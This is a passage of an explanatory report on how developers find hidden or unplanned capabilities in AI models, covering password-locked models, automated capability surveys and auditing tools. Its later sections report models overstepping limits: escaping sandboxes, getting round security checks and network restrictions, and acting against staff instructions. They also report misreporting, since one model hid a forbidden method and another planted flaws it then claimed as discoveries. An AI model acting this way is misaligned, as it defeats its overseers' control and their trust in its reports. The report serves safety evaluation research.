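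The researchers needed examples of goals and of behaviour that achieves them, but had no labelled recordings, so they assigned goals in hindsight. The software picked a random moment in a recording, treated what was happening then as the goal, and trained the network to predict the actions that had led up to it. To represent the goals, they used another existing model, MineCLIP, which converts short video clips and written phrases into lists of numbers. A clip of someone digging and the words "dig a hole" get similar lists. A small additional network translated written instructions into the list that a matching clip would have. The whole procedure cost $60 in computing.

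With suitable instructions, the resulting agent collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as the original. This comparison overstates the gain in skill, because nobody had asked the original agent to collect dirt. A better comparison is a network that started from random weights and received the same further training. It learned to collect dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees. The dirt figure is therefore poor evidence of a latent skill, but the ability to chop trees must have depended on what VPT had learned earlier.

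Even with the new input, the agent often ignored its instructions and went back to its old habits. Lifshitz and colleagues countered this by computing the network's preferences among actions twice, with the goal and without it, and exaggerating the difference:

```
final preference  =  (1 + λ) × (preference with goal)
                       −  λ  × (preference without goal)
```

If the agent's preference for swinging an axe is 1.0 with the goal "chop a tree" and 0.5 without it, then setting λ = 6 gives a final preference of 7 × 1.0 − 6 × 0.5 = 4. This makes the agent respond much more strongly to the goal without changing the network. Values of λ between 5 and 7 worked best, and with them the agent collected 15 times as much wood as with λ = 0.

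Wording also affected the results. The agent collected an average of 9.2 blocks when instructed to "get dirt" and 26.7 when given a longer version that repeated the request in several ways. When Lifshitz and colleagues directly requested a tower or wooden planks, the agent almost never succeeded. When they told it to gather the materials first and then build, it made a tower in half of the attempts and planks in 70 per cent. A developer who had tried only the direct request would have recorded both skills as missing. However, because the researchers supplied the plan, the agent showed only that it could carry out each stage, not that it could work out the order.

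### Skills that appear before prompts can reach them

In the Minecraft experiments, nobody knows exactly when VPT became able to chop trees. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, timed the gap between when a model acquires a skill and when it responds to an ordinary request for it. They trained diffusion models, which generate images, on simple pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested whether the models could draw a small blue one.

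With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did. The researchers then tried adding the direction for "blue" or "small" to the model's activations and, separately, exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for example by requesting a stronger blue than in any training picture. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

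The same interventions failed on checkpoints from before about 6,000 steps, so something in the model must have changed around then. This suggests that the interventions revealed the skill instead of supplying it. The researchers also took the part of the network that reads the prompt from a finished model and moved it into earlier checkpoints. With this part in place, checkpoints from about 6,000 steps onward could draw small blue circles. The model had apparently learned to combine size and colour before it learned to connect this ability to the prompt.

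In a more realistic experiment with photographs of celebrities, ordinary prompts still failed to produce pictures of a woman with a hat after two million training steps, although intervening on the model's activations produced them. The researchers caution that their concepts were simple and mostly came from synthetic data. They suggest that the same happens in other generative models, but this is a hypothesis for language models.

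### Hiding a skill on purpose

The best way to judge a method for finding latent skills is to test it on a skill that someone has hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a capable language model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Since they knew how well the model did with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden skill each method recovered.

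Under one definition, a model has a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the skill. For example, asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not.

The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. In programming, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion whenever the password was missing. Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers from other sources, such as GPT-4:

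- In the three tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill, and 512 examples were hardly better than four.
- The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a whole answer.
- In finding mistakes, the model never got back to its level with the password, however many examples it saw.

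Such rapid recovery is hard to explain as new learning, since one example is too little to teach a model to program. Training on one kind of mathematics problem also unlocked the others, and in many cases this worked even when each subject had its own password. This suggests that developers looking for unplanned capabilities may not have to name every hidden skill to bring it out. However, training on examples from a subject that had not been locked did not work very well.

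A developer lacks good examples of a skill that nobody has thought of or that no person has. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also used examples from a mediocre model. The locked model became better than the model that had written the examples. But it often remained far below its real ability, even with more examples, so a developer who relied only on such examples would often underestimate it.

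They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise a good answer. In one version, the locked model went through 50 rounds of answering 640 problems and then training on its 64 best answers. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in finding mistakes, but it worked poorly in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated was almost never right.

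Reinforcement learning can miss a latent skill if the locked model almost never shows it at the start, because training needs some correct answers to reinforce. If the model gives a correct answer 1 per cent of the time, a round of 640 attempts should contain about six. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 94 per cent chance that the round contains none. If it contains none, the software keeps 64 wrong answers at random, and the model learns nothing useful from them.

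These results may overstate how well the methods work, because a password is a simple kind of lock. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks from scratch with the lock already in place, the networks needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. They also point out that they had specifically trained the strong behaviour, so it may have been easier to elicit than a natural latent skill would be. The hide-and-seek agents support this concern, because fine-tuning did not bring out their ability to build shelters even though nobody had hidden it.

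### Does reinforcement learning create skills or surface them?

Language models now undergo a great deal of reinforcement learning after training on human text. Throughout 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about whether this mostly makes existing skills more reliable or creates new ones. If the skills already exist, a developer can find many of a new model's abilities by studying the earlier model more closely. If they are new, the developer has to search again after each round of training.

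Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly surfaces existing skills. They studied training on problems with answers that software can check, and compared models before and after it using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has made n attempts at a problem and c of them were correct, the estimate is

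```
pass@k  =  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For a problem that a model solved in 5 of 256 attempts, this gives 2 per cent at k = 1, 77 per cent at k = 64 and 100 per cent at k = 256. A large k thus detects skills that a model has but seldom uses.

Here are their results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 821 difficult mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

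| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate for single attempts, but with 256 attempts the original model solved about 43 more problems than the trained one. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images. With many attempts at a set of 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the original model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

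One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in one set of school mathematics. Of the 25 that the original model had solved, 24 had at least one valid solution. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests. The measure can also detect new skills, since a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than the original at every value of k.

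The claim that training narrows what a model can do is less well supported. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three raised the model's score at 256 attempts on the 821 problems, and all six raised it on another set, though by at most 1.2 percentage points in either case. The losses appeared mainly after longer training with one algorithm.

Others argue that longer or better-organised training does create new skills. The ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) work made this claim in 2025, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes it for training on problems chosen and ordered by a curriculum. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports large gains from prolonged training of a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, including 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent in logic puzzles. But higher scores alone can't show that a skill is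 new, because Yue and colleagues also expect them. The trained model would have to solve a problem that the original model can't solve even after a very large number of attempts.

Two studies from 2026 reach conclusions between these positions, though closer to that of Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, always choosing the likeliest next word, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. But when the researchers restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and continued it for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent, even by a lenient standard meant to separate reasoning from formatting. They regard this as a modest gain in reasoning, but it could also be the improvement in reliability that Yue and colleagues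 describe.

*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before reinforcement learning began. Some models had learned to reason only forwards from the given facts, some only backwards from the goal, and some had seen both. Each strategy suited one of two types of problem. Reinforcement learning taught the models with one strategy to apply it to longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 50 to 60 per cent because they never discovered the other strategy. The models that had seen both learned to choose the right one for each problem.

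None of this applies to the XLand agent, which started with no knowledge, so reinforcement learning must have created everything it can do. Yue and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a language model can produce so many texts that random exploration would almost never find a good answer. The model therefore has to rely on what it learned from human writing, which keeps it close to what it already knows. They suggest that models might get past this limit by interacting with an environment over many steps. Developers increasingly train models this way, but the experiments described here used single answers and models with at most 32 billion parameters.

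Long tasks also blur the distinction between latent and new skills. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so in practice a developer would never see it succeed. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model will complete the task 36 per cent of the time. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the ability is new to anyone who has to decide what the model can do. A developer could anticipate it by testing the old model on each step separately, but only if somebody has thought of the task.

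## Automated surveys of what foundation models can do

Language models can also generate tasks quickly and cheaply, so several groups have used one model to survey what another can do. These groups mostly study foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie chatbots and many agents. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes one such survey, ACD, which needs no prepared list of capabilities.

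### How Automated Capability Discovery works

ACD gives one model the role of "scientist" and another the role of "subject", and the same model can fill both. The archive starts with a few trivial task families, such as repeating a greeting. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The software shows the scientist one earlier family that the subject solved, with its code, and summaries of several others. It asks for a new family that might reveal a surprising ability or failure.
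2. The scientist writes a Python program containing two tasks, instructions for the subject, and a scoring function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a program can't easily check the answer, the function can ask GPT-4o to judge it.
3. The software tries the tasks on the subject and reports the results to the scientist, which has up to five chances to fix errors or adjust the difficulty.
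4. The software converts a description of the family into a list of numbers and finds the five closest families in the archive. GPT-4o compares them and rejects the new family unless it is "interestingly new".
5. The subject makes five attempts. If at least 60 per cent succeed, the archive records a capability, and otherwise a failure.

The threshold in the last step makes sense for identifying what a model does reliably, but it hides rarer skills. A subject that solves a task in 30 per cent of its attempts has only a 16 per cent chance of succeeding at least three times out of five, so the archive will usually record a failure. Saving the number of successes as well would help someone looking for unplanned capabilities.

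### What the survey found in GPT-4o

In the main experiment, GPT-4o filled both roles for 5,000 rounds. The filter accepted 1,330 families, which clustering software sorted into 25 groups, including computer code, legal texts, recipes and jokes. The run cost $450, or about $0.34 for each family that passed the filter. The figure of about $0.10 per task that Lu and colleagues give is the cost per round.

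One of the surprising failures was in simple arithmetic. GPT-4o was asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12.

One success was a logic puzzle about five neighbours, in which GPT-4o correctly identified who drinks water and who owns the zebra. Lu and colleagues could not find this version online and regard the result as unexpectedly strong reasoning. However, the 15 clues they print closely resemble those of a famous puzzle that has circulated for decades, so GPT-4o may have memorised the answer.

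The researchers had to pick out these examples by hand. They first asked crowd workers which results were surprising, but the workers chose about 37 per cent of them, far too many to be useful. They also asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but its choices often differed from the researchers' own. A developer who runs such a survey will therefore still need somebody to read through a long list of tasks.

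Crowd workers also checked the survey and judged 92.2 per cent of its tasks clear and valid. Their scores largely agreed with the automated ones, with an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines the share of software-accepted answers that people also accepted with the share of human-accepted answers that the software also accepted. Agreement was worse on very difficult tasks.

An F1 of 0.86 is less impressive if most answers are correct. If people accept 75 per cent of the answers, a judge that accepts everything would also score 0.86. The success rates for the 25 groups imply that the automated scoring accepted about 89 per cent of answers. Lu and colleagues call their F1 scores class-balanced, which may mean that they corrected for this, but they don't explain how.

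### Why new tasks kept appearing

After 5,000 rounds, the filter still accepted about 20 per cent of new proposals. The survey was therefore unfinished, but this rate doesn't measure the share of GPT-4o's capabilities that remained undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't apply because ACD shows the scientist earlier tasks and tells it to propose something different, so the proposals aren't independent draws.

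The 20 per cent could therefore be far too high or far too low as a measure of what is missing. The scientist could keep combining familiar skills forever, for example by requesting a recipe in the form of a contract and then a joke in the form of a recipe, which would make the figure too high. It would be too low if the scientist ran out of ideas while the subject still had many untested skills.

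The survey's results depend heavily on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed the tasks, the survey collected 2,873 families in 46 groups. GPT-4o was the subject and the novelty filter in both runs, so the difference did not come from a more capable subject. Claude's proposals were more unusual, but they often shared the same themes, and nine of the 46 group names include the word "quantum". Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists for this reason.

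They also repeated the survey with three random seeds, for 500 rounds each, and got similar collections, which they call a stable "capability signature" of the subject. This stability could equally come from the scientist's tendencies, since GPT-4o was both scientist and subject in every run.

There are also far more tasks than capabilities. According to one version of the abstract of *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, ACD reveals thousands of capabilities. The version in a library catalogue instead refers to thousands of tasks and dozens of broader capability areas, which is closer to what the survey measured.

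### Starting from a named behaviour

Other methods are less open but search more thoroughly. In a model-written evaluation, people choose what to test and a language model writes the test items. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) cites work by Perez and colleagues from 2022 and 2023 as examples of evaluations in which models play a role, and attributes interest in such evaluations to the cost of benchmarks and manual testing.

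*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) partly automates building a test of how agents use tools. The researchers collected 27,902 tool operations from existing benchmarks and used software to label each one as internal or external. Three people relabelled 400 of the tools and agreed with the software 90.41 per cent of the time. The resulting test is large but targets one chosen ability, so it is unlikely to reveal a quite different one.

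An investigator agent instead starts with a description of a behaviour and searches for a prompt that brings it out. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train a language model to do this in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. They first collect ordinary prompts and a target model's responses, and train the investigator to take a response and write a prompt that could have produced it. The investigator then writes several prompts for the same response, and they train it to favour those that make the target more likely to give that response.

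At this stage the investigator often settles on one trick, such as telling the target to repeat the desired sentence. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeat the training with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions would have written:

```
reward for prompt x  =  log P(target gives response y after x)
                        − λ × log P(earlier investigators write x for y)
```

Suppose λ is 0.2. A "repeat after me" prompt works 90 per cent of the time, and earlier versions write it half the time, so its reward is −0.11 + 0.14 = 0.03. An unfamiliar prompt works only 40 per cent of the time, but earlier versions write it once in a thousand times, so its reward is −0.92 + 1.38 = 0.46, and training favours it.

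For behaviours that can be described but not specified word for word, a second model checks the response against the description. Most experiments used a small target, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and allowed the investigator a single message. The investigator elicited false claims in 85 per cent of cases and odd behaviours described in a psychology manual in over 80 per cent.

This method suits a developer who already suspects that a model has a particular latent skill. A prompt that supplies the skill itself, such as a request to repeat the answer, doesn't count as a success. Developers could also combine ACD with an investigator, using the failures ACD records as the descriptions and having the investigator search for prompts that turn those failures into successes.

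### Predicting results on untested tasks

If a model scores similarly on similar capabilities, a developer can estimate some of its scores without running the tests. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, then write and check 8,529 problems. Their software maps the description of each capability to a point, placing similar descriptions close together. After testing a model on a few capabilities, it predicts the model's scores on the rest from nearby capabilities and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It can then test the capability with the most uncertain prediction, or the one whose result would most reduce the overall uncertainty.

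This reduces the number of tests needed, but it assumes that scores change smoothly between similar capabilities, which would not hold for an isolated skill. The predictions also cover only capabilities on o4-mini's list.

Ability scales avoid the need for a list of capabilities that resemble the new task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 sets of instructions for rating a question's demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding other minds. Each scale starts at 0 for no demand and has no upper limit, though the instructions group all levels from 5 up. For example, a story in which Sally looks for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

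A language model rated 16,108 questions on all 18 scales, which gave 289,944 ratings. The researchers then estimated the abilities of 15 language models from how their success changed as the demands rose. To predict the result of a new task, a developer can compare its demands with a model's abilities, as in this simplified case with four scales from Zhou and colleagues:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
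|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only 2. Zhou and colleagues get better predictions by training a small program on the ratings and past results. This program beat others that used the question's text directly, especially on new kinds of task.

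Two of the scales measure features that make a question harder or easier without changing the skill it requires. One measures volume, because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right. The other measures how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised common ones. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. A developer who ignores these features could mistake a lucky guess or a remembered answer for a capability.

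Developers can't use the scales to identify tasks that nobody has thought of, and they may miss a skill that no scale describes. But the scales give them a firm expectation of how a model will perform on each task. If the model repeatedly succeeds where its ratings predict failure, it may have an unplanned capability, and developers at least know which results to examine.

### Surveying agents that use tools

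The models in the ACD experiments date from 2024, and each task was a single exchange of text. Such tasks can reveal little about what a model can do over many steps with tools. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for autonomous capabilities, gave GPT-4o simple software for acting as an agent and tested it on 77 tasks in 30 families. GPT-4o performed about as well as people who had 30 minutes, a comparison that ACD's 1,330 task families could not have supported.

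Testing an agent requires giving it an environment to act in as well as a question. Petri, a widely used testing tool, has one model (the auditor) invent a scenario and simulate the environment. If the agent under test tries to open a file or run a command, the auditor writes the result. A third model reads the transcript and scores how strongly the agent showed the behaviour in question.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) applies this method to a current model, with Claude Opus 5 as the main auditor. The auditor made mistakes in its simulation, and GPT-6 Astra noticed some of them. So the researchers gave the auditor simple tools for details it got wrong, such as hashes, the fixed strings of characters calculated from a file. They also prompted it to notice when Astra had caught an error and to write a corrected result. The auditor could also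 return to an earlier point and try again.

A simulated environment lets developers test an agent with tools that would be slow or dangerous to provide for real. But the results can understate or overstate what the agent can do. An agent that recognises the simulation may act differently, and one that appears to exploit a system may have succeeded only because the auditor wrote that it did. To confirm a capability, rather than a willingness to try something, the developer should repeat the task in a real but isolated environment.

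*Audit tools of the trade* reports that results can also be sensitive to the context an auditor receives. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) adds that a repeated audit may find fewer failures because the model improved, because someone changed the detector, or because the attack generator became outdated. It recommends recording the version of every model and prompt in the audit.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests the investigators on models with known hidden behaviours, much as Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models. Its investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5 with various sets of tools, some of which read or change the target's activations. It runs 16 times for each combination of target and tool set, so that one lucky search doesn't decide the result.

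Petri and AuditBench still look for particular behaviours, so they are less open-ended than ACD. *Lomekwi* (2026) points out a related gap in tests of tool use. Existing benchmarks provide a tool or explain how to make one, so they can't show whether a model would build one unprompted. *Lomekwi* uses small artificial environments to measure separately whether a model finds the parts, works out how to combine them, and uses the finished tool efficiently. A survey of an XLand agent would likewise need to measure building a ramp separately from using one.

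### Can a model test what it doesn't understand?

The main objection to automated surveys is that a model can't propose or grade tasks it doesn't understand. This matters most when a new model is more capable than any model available to survey it.

On grading, Lu and colleagues reply that recognising a correct solution is often easier than producing one. This is clearly true when a short program can check the answer. For example, Llama 3 filled in a small Sudoku grid by overwriting two of the four given numbers, which a few lines of code can detect. A scientist can even write a fair test of a skill it lacks. It can multiply two large primes, ask for the factors of the product, and check the answer with one multiplication, even though the factors may be extremely hard to find.

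Judging a contract, an explanation or social advice may take nearly as much knowledge as writing it. In the GPT-4o survey, GPT-4o had a success rate of 100 per cent on the 168 tasks in four groups (social dialogue, legal texts, metaphors and recipes). A program can't score most of these tasks, so GPT-4o was probably judging its own writing. As tasks got harder, the automated success rate hardly changed, while the success rate according to human raters dropped steeply. But the raters had at most two minutes per task, so their scores on the hardest tasks may be wrong too.

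Even one of the hand-picked successes is doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid from its front, side and top views. The front view was a square with a triangle on top, but GPT-4o answered that the solid was a square pyramid, which would look like a plain triangle from the front. The automated scoring accepted this answer, and Lu and colleagues present it as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The task itself may also be faulty, because the front view is 7 units high (a 4-unit square plus a 3-unit triangle) while the side view is only 5.

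The judge also rejected correct answers, including the right volume for a cone with its top cut off. Lu and colleagues say such errors can happen when the answer is extracted incorrectly. In this case, the task also required all the steps, but the judge received only the final line.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) adds stricter checks to ACD's task generation. The scientist must first attempt its own task, which helps expose faulty scoring code and logical errors. The system also runs model-written code, so it can check more answers programmatically. If no model in the current population can solve a task, the system discards it and restores its predecessor.

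That last rule removes impossible tasks, but it also removes tasks that only a future model could solve. Dai and colleagues want to breed varied models, so this loss matters little to them. A developer looking for unplanned capabilities should keep the unsolved tasks and test every new checkpoint on them, because the first success could indicate a new capability.

The objection applies less to proposing tasks than to grading them, because a scientist only has to describe a result, not know how to achieve it. A language model that had never thought of ramps could still propose that the XLand agent reach a pyramid on a floor with no way up, and XLand's own software would detect success. Software can check much of what agents now do with computers in the same way, by testing whether a program runs or a file arrives.

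The scientist still has to think of a result worth requesting. GPT-4o did not come up with many of the tasks that Claude proposed, even though it was surveying itself. Both would probably miss a skill that people have never written about and that leaves no result a program can measure.

Checking the result also reveals little about the method. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that automated detectors of agent behaviour could produce labels that were correct under their own rules but described the agent's actions incompletely or misleadingly. XLand's software, for instance, would record the same success whether the agent reached the pyramid by building a ramp or by slipping through a gap in the wall.

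## Observation of agents during training and use

An automated survey covers only the tasks included in it. Agents also act in millions of training episodes and, later, on whatever employees and customers ask of them. Developers can search training logs, records of internal use, users' conversations and incident reports for behavior that no tester anticipated.

### Surprising ability and surprising conduct

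Accounts of unplanned capabilities often don't distinguish between two kinds of surprise. An agent may do something its developers didn't know it could do, or it may do something they knew it could do, but in a situation where it shouldn't.

An agent's action reveals an unplanned capability only if its developers are surprised that the agent could do it, not just that it did. One way to check is to consider whether the same action would have surprised them if they had requested it in a test. If an office agent deletes a colleague's files without permission, its developers will be alarmed, but they would not have been surprised to see it delete files on request. If it breaks the encryption on those files, they would have been surprised even if they had asked for it.

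### Reading the training logs

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave its language model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners instead of releasing it generally. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts.

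The most notable finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut to the task. It attempted this in about 0.05 per cent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. Someone who read 100 random transcripts would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing no attempt.

This was mainly surprising behavior, since the model was breaking a restriction, but each success also proved that the model was able to get around it. The technique matched one the model used in a separate test, when an investigator model explicitly asked it to find a way out.

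Outsiders don't see these logs, and even the researchers mostly see summaries, which may omit details that the summarising model didn't recognise as odd. A sample of transcripts can also miss rare behaviour. The behaviour researchers do find can be hard to interpret. Anthropic saw milder forms of the later misbehaviour during training but could not tell how they would carry over to real use.

### What a day of testing missed

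Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model before allowing widespread internal use, which it had not done for any earlier model. Specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks, one of which replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. They found no evidence that the model was pursuing consistent goals of its own, and staff began to use it on 24 February. A few dozen significant incidents followed. Anthropic acknowledges that the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in monitored internal use.

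The table classifies some of the behaviours that Anthropic saw in testing and internal use. All of them come from early versions of the model.

| What the model did | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|
| Escaped from an isolated computer when a tester asked it to, then posted details of its method on public websites | The escape showed ability, and the posting was conduct |
| Stopped every user's evaluation jobs when a researcher had asked it to stop one | Conduct |
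| Put internal technical material on a public web page | Conduct |
| Obtained an answer by a forbidden method and tried to hide this | Conduct |
| Inserted flaws into software it was checking, then reported them as discoveries | Conduct |

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed so much: the model playing the user struggled to simulate very long sessions, the worst behaviours were rare, and a small test group could not use the model in as many ways as the whole company later did. A small pilot with outside partners also produced no reports of serious incidents, which is unsurprising if the behaviours were rare. Automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's outputs, and at that rate a batch of 1,000 outputs has a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

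These figures count only what the monitoring caught. According to a correction in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system, covered only one key component of the monitoring. The true rates could therefore be higher.

Most of the incidents involved unexpected behavior rather than unexpected abilities, but the model's growing ability helped cause them. In Anthropic's tests of the model's tendencies, even the early versions appeared less risky than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the danger to the model's greater skill and to the harder tasks staff gave it as a result.

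### Was Mythos Preview's hacking ability a by-product?

Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software is the clearest recent example of an unexpected capability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this skill, which they call "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

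Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. The team also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten targets.

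Outsiders can't check what Anthropic trained for, but the explanation is plausible. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the improvements that help a model repair flaws also help it exploit them. Someone who knew that the company was improving the model's programming could therefore have predicted some gain in hacking, if not its size.

By the strict definition, this was not an unplanned capability. Anthropic may not have trained for it, but it had long used benchmarks to track its models' ability to find and exploit flaws. It discovered the size of the improvement through directed tests, not by watching ordinary use. The existing benchmarks had become mostly too easy for Mythos Preview, so the researchers told it to look for flaws that nobody had yet found, which also meant it could not be remembering the answers. Informal use added to the evidence when engineers with no formal security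 training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. AISI had explicitly directed it to do so and given it network access, so the result is evidence of the model's ability but not of how it behaves unprompted. External testers quoted in the system card found that the model's performance was still improving at the largest amount of text they let it process, so their scores are lower bounds on its ability.

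Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports skeptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of benchmarks without causing a catastrophe. That is a fair challenge to claims about how exceptional or dangerous Mythos was, but it doesn't settle whether the model's cyber skills were a by-product of other training. That explanation would become more credible if several developers' models gained these skills without specific training.

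Anthropic has since studied the skill more closely. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they had been most concerned about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks. Now that this ability has been identified, developers can measure it in every later model.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives the most detailed account of internal use revealing failures that existing evaluations had missed. It concerns a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group of staff saw the failures while using the model under monitoring, and OpenAI paused access.

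One failure arose in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. An AI model working on the contest found a better way to reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) during training. Staff had told it to post its results only to the internal messaging service Slack, but the contest instructions called for submitting them to a public GitHub repository. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the isolated environment that should have blocked outside access, and then submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step.

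Submitting the results was unexpected behaviour rather than a new capability, because any coding agent can make such a submission. Finding the weakness is harder to classify. OpenAI emphasises the model's persistence, which alone can turn a negligible skill into a practical one. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of finding a weakness, a model that stops after five attempts succeeds in about 5 per cent of runs, while one that makes 200 attempts succeeds in about 87 per cent. OpenAI could investigate this by instructing an earlier model to keep trying for an hour in a closed copy of the same environment. If the earlier model also found the weakness, only the tendency to keep trying was new.

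In the other main example, staff asked the model to solve a problem, and it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check, and it said so both to the user and in its written reasoning. This example, too, mainly concerned the model's conduct. The existing controls judged each action separately, and OpenAI explains that steps that look harmless individually can together lead to a result that nobody would approve.

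The company made four changes before it restored limited access:

- It wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

The second change makes it harder to separate ability from conduct. Some of the bad conduct apparently came from a missing ability, since the model was worse at remembering its instructions in long runs, and training its memory improved its behavior.

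To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

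OpenAI gives no rates, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. The replay also covered only known kinds of failure, and randomness means that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour. More importantly for detecting capabilities, most of these changes restrain the model's behaviour without removing its capabilities. Future logs should contain fewer sandbox escapes, but that would not show that the model can no longer find one, just as testing a password-locked model without the password does not show what it can do.

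The contest also shows the drawback of discovering something only after it happens. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it.

### Sorting users' conversations

A publicly released model receives far more requests than any staff could read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding patterns in them. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and uses these to group similar summaries. A model then writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. An analyst can move from a broad category, such as writing, to a narrower one without reading the original conversations.

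Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, which is cheap enough to run it often. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

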